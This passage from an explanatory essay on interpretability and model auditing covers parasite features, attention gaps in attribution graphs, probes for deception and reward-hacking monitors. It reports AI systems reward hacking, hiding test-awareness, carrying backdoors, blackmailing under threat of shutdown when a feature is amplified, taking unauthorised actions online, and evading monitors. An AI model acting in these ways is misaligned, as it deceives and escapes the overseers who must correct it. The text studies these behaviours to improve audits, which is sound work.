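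An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned mapping failed on the test sentences. Restricting the mapping to rotations made the scores follow the model's real ability much more closely as training progressed. But that restriction is justified only if the network stores the variable linearly, which is part of what the tester wants to find out. If a rotation fails and a more complex mapping succeeds, the complex mapping could have found a nonlinear variable or constructed one.

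### Spurious variables in linear mappings

Linear mappings can also construct variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no connections to anything later, so it can't affect the output. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

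Suppose the first coordinate is the useless gender neuron and the second controls the verb, which is plural when that coordinate is above zero. "The man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" at (1, −0.5), so both correctly take a singular verb. The search may choose the diagonal direction between the two coordinates. Swapping the value along this direction for "the woman" into the sentence about the man then moves its activation by (1, 1), to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The two sentences differ only in the first coordinate, but moving along the diagonal also changes the second. The result looks like evidence that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although gender has no effect on the verb in this example.

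Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and found one for this absurd rule in a real model, Pythia-1b. A second case is more worrying because the algorithm, which uses a carry variable, was plausible. Other researchers had proposed it for Llama 3.1 8B, but rotations had failed to find the variable. A slightly more flexible linear mapping made the swaps work. Yet removing the two dimensions it found lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the dimensions are unused. The graph for 36 + 59 gives another reason for doubt, because if Llama also combines a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit, it may have no carry variable to find.

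A tester may be able to detect this problem in any learned direction by checking whether unaltered sentences lie on the side of the boundary that the supposed rule predicts. In the imaginary sentences, "the woman" is on the singular side before any swap, although the supposed gender rule requires a plural verb. When Sutter and colleagues tested ordinary agreement, where the model does use the subject's number, the unaltered sentences lay on the side that matched their verbs. It also makes sense to keep some names or numbers out of training and to repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights.

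An earlier dispute concerned a special case of the same effect. Makelov and colleagues argued that swaps along a learned direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that a method which predicts and controls behaviour is still useful, and that a real variable may lie partly along directions with no effect on the output. Both points seem right, but they matter for different purposes. A parasite feature may be good enough for someone who only wants to change the verb, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model bases its decisions on gender.

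### What a traced path leaves out

The largest gap in current circuit tracing is attention. A transformer's attention mechanism selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Attribution graphs and RelP both hold that selection fixed. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs capture the information that moves between tokens, "but not why the model moved that information".

Suppose the final token's attention weight on "Dallas" is 0.8 because the question contains the word "state", and would otherwise be 0.1. The graph will show a strong path from "Dallas" to the answer but may show none from "state", even though changing that word would remove most of the path. Something like this may have happened when the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". In the graph, "National" had very little influence on the answer, "DAG", and Ameisen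 and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected attention. Arora and colleagues have not yet extended ADAG to attention patterns either. An auditor checking whether a word affected a decision should therefore change the word and rerun the model rather than rely on the graph.

People also make many of the choices that determine what a path looks like. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues chose the score and the threshold, excluded 12 neurons by hand, and selected 23 of the remaining 257 for the diagram. ADAG automates the grouping and the descriptions, but its users still choose how many groups to make (64 for the state capitals and 20 for the pills). Ameisen and colleagues leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as features that detect a maths problem, and they don't measure how well the simplified diagrams explain the output. A reader who sees only the final diagram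 can't tell how much other choices would have changed it.

Finally, an attribution graph describes only one prompt. The path for Dallas doesn't show that the model handles Chicago the same way, or even Dallas in a differently worded question. The fixed weights between features are the same for every prompt, but they include large connections between features that are never active together. Weighting the connections by how often the features are active together makes them easier to read, but also changes which ones look important. The fixed weights worked better on a narrow set of inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, most of the connections made sense.

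## Deciding what the evidence supports in a safety audit

Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident, although the service record in its prompt lists a collision. An auditor finds that a neuron labelled "deception" was active just before the answer. The auditor might report any of the four claims below, which range from modest to very strong.

| Claim | Tests it needs | Result that would refute it |
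|---|---|---|
| This neuron responds to deception-related text | Precision and recall on several kinds of text, including honest text with similar vocabulary | The neuron fires about as often on similar text that has nothing to do with deception |
| The model represents deception here | A probe trained on matched cases and tested on new kinds of deception | The probe gives the same output for lies and for honest answers in the same words |
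| The model gave this answer because of that representation | Swaps between matched prompts, with random directions as a control and a search for backups | Giving the representation its value from an honest run leaves the answer just as likely, even after possible backups get the same treatment |
| No such representation exists in this model | No finite set of tests is enough | A single well-controlled probe finds one |

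### Text about deception and text that deceives

"Deception-related text" could mean text that discusses deception, such as a news report about fraud, or text that deceives, such as a scam email that never mentions lying. Suppose a neuron fires on 180 of 200 fraud reports, 10 of 200 scam emails and 8 of 200 ordinary emails. "Discussions of deception" would be a reasonable label, but "deceptive text" would be wrong, because the neuron fires about as often on ordinary emails as on scams. The neuron would also be a poor monitor for the chatbot, which can mislead a customer without discussing deception.

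### Whether the model represents deception here

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes need carefully chosen data and detect correlations rather than causal variables. For example, a probe trained to separate fraud reports from recipes could succeed just by recognising words about money.

For the chatbot, the auditor could write four versions of the conversation. The service record either lists a collision or doesn't, and the auditor supplies the answer "one accident" or "no accidents". No weighted count of words can pick out the two false answers, because each record and each answer appears in one true version and one false one. If a linear probe separates the true answers from the false ones, the model has probably compared the answer with the record. The auditor should also try the probe on a copy of the model with random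 weights, since even random layers can mix words in ways that help a probe.

A false answer isn't always deceptive. The customer might have asked the chatbot to play a dishonest salesman, or the chatbot might have misread the record. If the probe responds just as strongly in the role-play, the auditor should make only the weaker claim that the model represented the answer as false. If the probe fails altogether, then this probe can't read deception from this layer, but the model might still represent deception nonlinearly or in another layer.

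A correlation can be enough for monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's probes can detect reward hacking in real time. The signal doesn't have to cause the cheating for this kind of monitor to work, as long as it still accompanies cheating on new tasks.

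An auditor may also find a representation nobody was looking for. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written descriptions of activations and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. They supported their audit findings with independent methods. This kind of awareness makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, but they would need to intervene on the awareness to show that it changed the behaviour.

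### Whether the representation produced the answer

A representation that first appears after the words "no accidents" can't have caused them. In the four written conversations, the model can detect a false answer only after processing it. The auditor therefore has to look for the representation at the last token before the answer, in conversations where the model generates the answer itself.

Suppose the chatbot gives the false answer 90% of the time when its instructions mention a sales target and 5% of the time when they don't. The auditor runs the version with the target, but sets the activation along the probe's direction to its value from the other version. If the false answer now appears 30% of the time, the swap has removed about 59% of the target's effect, measured in log-odds. If equally large changes along random directions do much less, this is good evidence that the sales target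 affects the answer partly through the probe's direction.

A direction that helps detect a behaviour may not help control it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to make probes for detecting such models. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but in practice a user wouldn't know the trigger. Steering is cruder than a swap between matched prompts, so the failure doesn't prove that the backdoors don't depend on the probe's direction. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so an auditor should read those answers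 too.

Labels are especially unreliable for deciding which unit caused a behaviour. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a Claude model for the colour of grass. Two transcoder features were active on the word "green". They had similar top examples and both promoted words for green, but only one changed the answer when inhibited, from "Green" to "Red". The other was connected to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers instead asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. If they had tested it only on the question about grass, they might have concluded that it had no effect.

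They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they inhibited it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Score |
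|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, guessing would rank the right feature third on average. The top examples alone would improve the average rank only to about 2.8, and all the information together to about 2.4. This is a small, preliminary experiment on transcoder features, but it suggests that an auditor shouldn't choose a cause by reading labels. The list of downstream features is better for deciding what to test first.

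The same researchers tested features related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail the person, while amplifying the others had no effect. The effective feature was connected to features for acting on desperation, and the others to features for discussing it. The experiment shows that amplifying this feature can produce blackmail. To show that the feature caused blackmail in an unaltered run, an investigator would have to reduce it in that run and see whether the blackmail stopped.

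### Why labels cannot show that a representation is absent

An auditor can't conclude that a model doesn't represent deception just because none of its neuron labels mention it. The model may represent deception across several neurons, or in one whose label describes something else.

Longer lists of features help, but no one has a complete list. *Time* reported that Anthropic's researchers had identified millions of features in a Claude Sonnet model but thought the true number was far higher. Finding them all with the techniques available then would have taken more computing power than training the model. Even a list that explained all the activations in a large collection of text could miss a direction that matters only after a rare trigger.

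Any capable language model has to represent deception, so it would be more useful for an auditor to report how often the audit would detect a dangerous behaviour if the model had one than to report that the model represents deception. One way to estimate this rate is to train copies of the model with different hidden behaviours and give them to auditors who don't know what to look for. If the auditors find all 20 hidden behaviours, we can be 95% confident that they would find at least 86% of similar ones ($0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$).

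The detection rate determines how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour before the audit, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it detects 80% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

If it detects 30%, the chance falls only to about 7%. Both estimates depend on how closely the planted behaviours resemble real ones. A behaviour trained in an afternoon may be much easier to find than one that developed over months.

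### What Shone and Dunlap found in practice

Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety audits of open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activated a neuron most, its automated description, and the words that the Jacobian lens reads from its output vector. Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, these neurons needed no labelled examples or extra training.

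The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over keyword search suggests that they detect more than obvious words. The neurons are most useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples. An auditor could check the text they flag and use the confirmed cases to train a classifier.

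Because harmful replies are rare, most replies that a neuron flags may be harmless. The neuron may therefore be good enough for choosing replies to review, but not for blocking them automatically.

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), used "safety neurons" to predict whether a reply would contain harmful content before the model wrote it. Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons as helpfulness training does made the model less safe, and activating them as safety training does made it less helpful. A "safety" label could therefore be good enough for detecting harmful replies but misleading for someone who plans to edit the neuron.

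Shone and Dunlap also steered the models by adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, which worked about as well as trained methods. This is good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour when a researcher adds them, but it doesn't show that the same neurons produced any particular answer, for the same reason that amplifying "desperation" didn't explain what happened in an unaltered run.

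For auditors, the most relevant experiments compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models were model organisms, meaning models trained to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, and others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. A third group came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs seem unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that could find the behaviours from the weights.

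Researchers who compared neurons before and after fine-tuning concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If this holds more widely, labels written for a base model should often remain useful after fine-tuning, and an auditor could concentrate on the neurons that changed most. This comparison is also much easier than cataloguing the whole model, because it covers only what fine-tuning changed. But it requires access to the base model and can't reveal flaws the base model already had. In a separate case study, most of the "unlearning" methods the researchers tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

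### Explanations on unusual inputs

testingthewaters argues that auditors can learn little from tests on ordinary text about the strange inputs that worry them most. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. In one proposed test, the model is given a list of observations from a randomly generated process with hidden states and must predict the next one. The model can't have memorised the pattern, so a label based on familiar text may not describe what a neuron does on this task.

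A little arithmetic supports the objection. If a fraction $q$ of the test text is unusual, the measured error of a label is

$$e = (1-q)\,e_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,e_{\text{unusual}}.$$

Suppose the label is wrong on 5% of ordinary passages, and one passage in 10,000 is a jailbreak. If the label is also wrong on 5% of jailbreaks, the measured error is 5%. If it is wrong on every jailbreak, the measured error is 5.01%. That difference is too small to notice, so an auditor needs to measure the error rate on jailbreaks separately.

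Tigges and colleagues have a partial answer. Their agents wrote texts from neuron descriptions, and those texts activated the neurons more strongly than ordinary text did. But the agents wrote the texts to match the descriptions, and a jailbreak is dangerous partly because it may activate a neuron in a way its description doesn't predict.

Auditors don't have to rely on descriptions of when neurons fire. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a description of its output should be more reliable on strange inputs than a description of what activates it. Later layers may still use the vector differently, so the safest option is a causal test on the strange input itself. Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model can also point to a hidden behaviour before anyone has found the input that triggers it.

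This reply works well for investigating an incident, because the investigator already has the unusual input and can run the swaps on it, but less well for predicting one. Auditors can reduce the risk by including jailbreaks and other odd text in the tests, and by treating a neuron's label as untested whenever the activation is outside the range where someone checked the label. Neither step covers inputs of a kind nobody has thought of.

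### How much coverage an audit needs

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the previous year. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In May 2024, for example, the team wrote on its Transformer Circuits Thread that scaling sparse autoencoders had been a major priority. It now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

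One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites recent incidents that have created a need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

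Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of these incidents. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. In all four, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

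A monitor for reward hacking can be useful even if nobody can name 90% of the concepts in the layer, provided that it catches most cheating without too many false alarms. Its developers should report how often it misses cheating on new tasks, because readers can learn almost nothing about that from the share of concepts with labels. If developers also train the model to avoid setting off the monitor, they need to repeat the test, since the model may learn to hide the signal and keep cheating.

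Investigating an incident needs fuller coverage, but only of the influences on one decision. Suppose an agent prefers an unauthorised action to stopping by 2.0 logits. The thought that it must finish the task contributes 3.0, and the thought that this is only a test contributes 2.5. Removing either one stops the action, so an investigator who finds only the first has found a real cause. But if developers fix only that cause, the preference falls to −1.0, and a new situation that adds 1.5 would raise it to 0.5, so the agent would act again. Investigators should therefore keep looking after they find one change that stops the action, and report how much of the preference they haven't explained.

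Much of Lindsey's case rests on how urgent the other work has become, so the shift in priorities isn't evidence that full decomposition is impossible. The shift does leave a gap, because a monitor for a known risk won't detect an unknown one. An audit should therefore also include an open-ended search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested automated agents on a benchmark that required them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with written descriptions of the model's activations outperformed the baselines, and could succeed even without access to its training data. Those descriptions often contain invented details, so an auditor should use them to choose what to test next rather than as findings.
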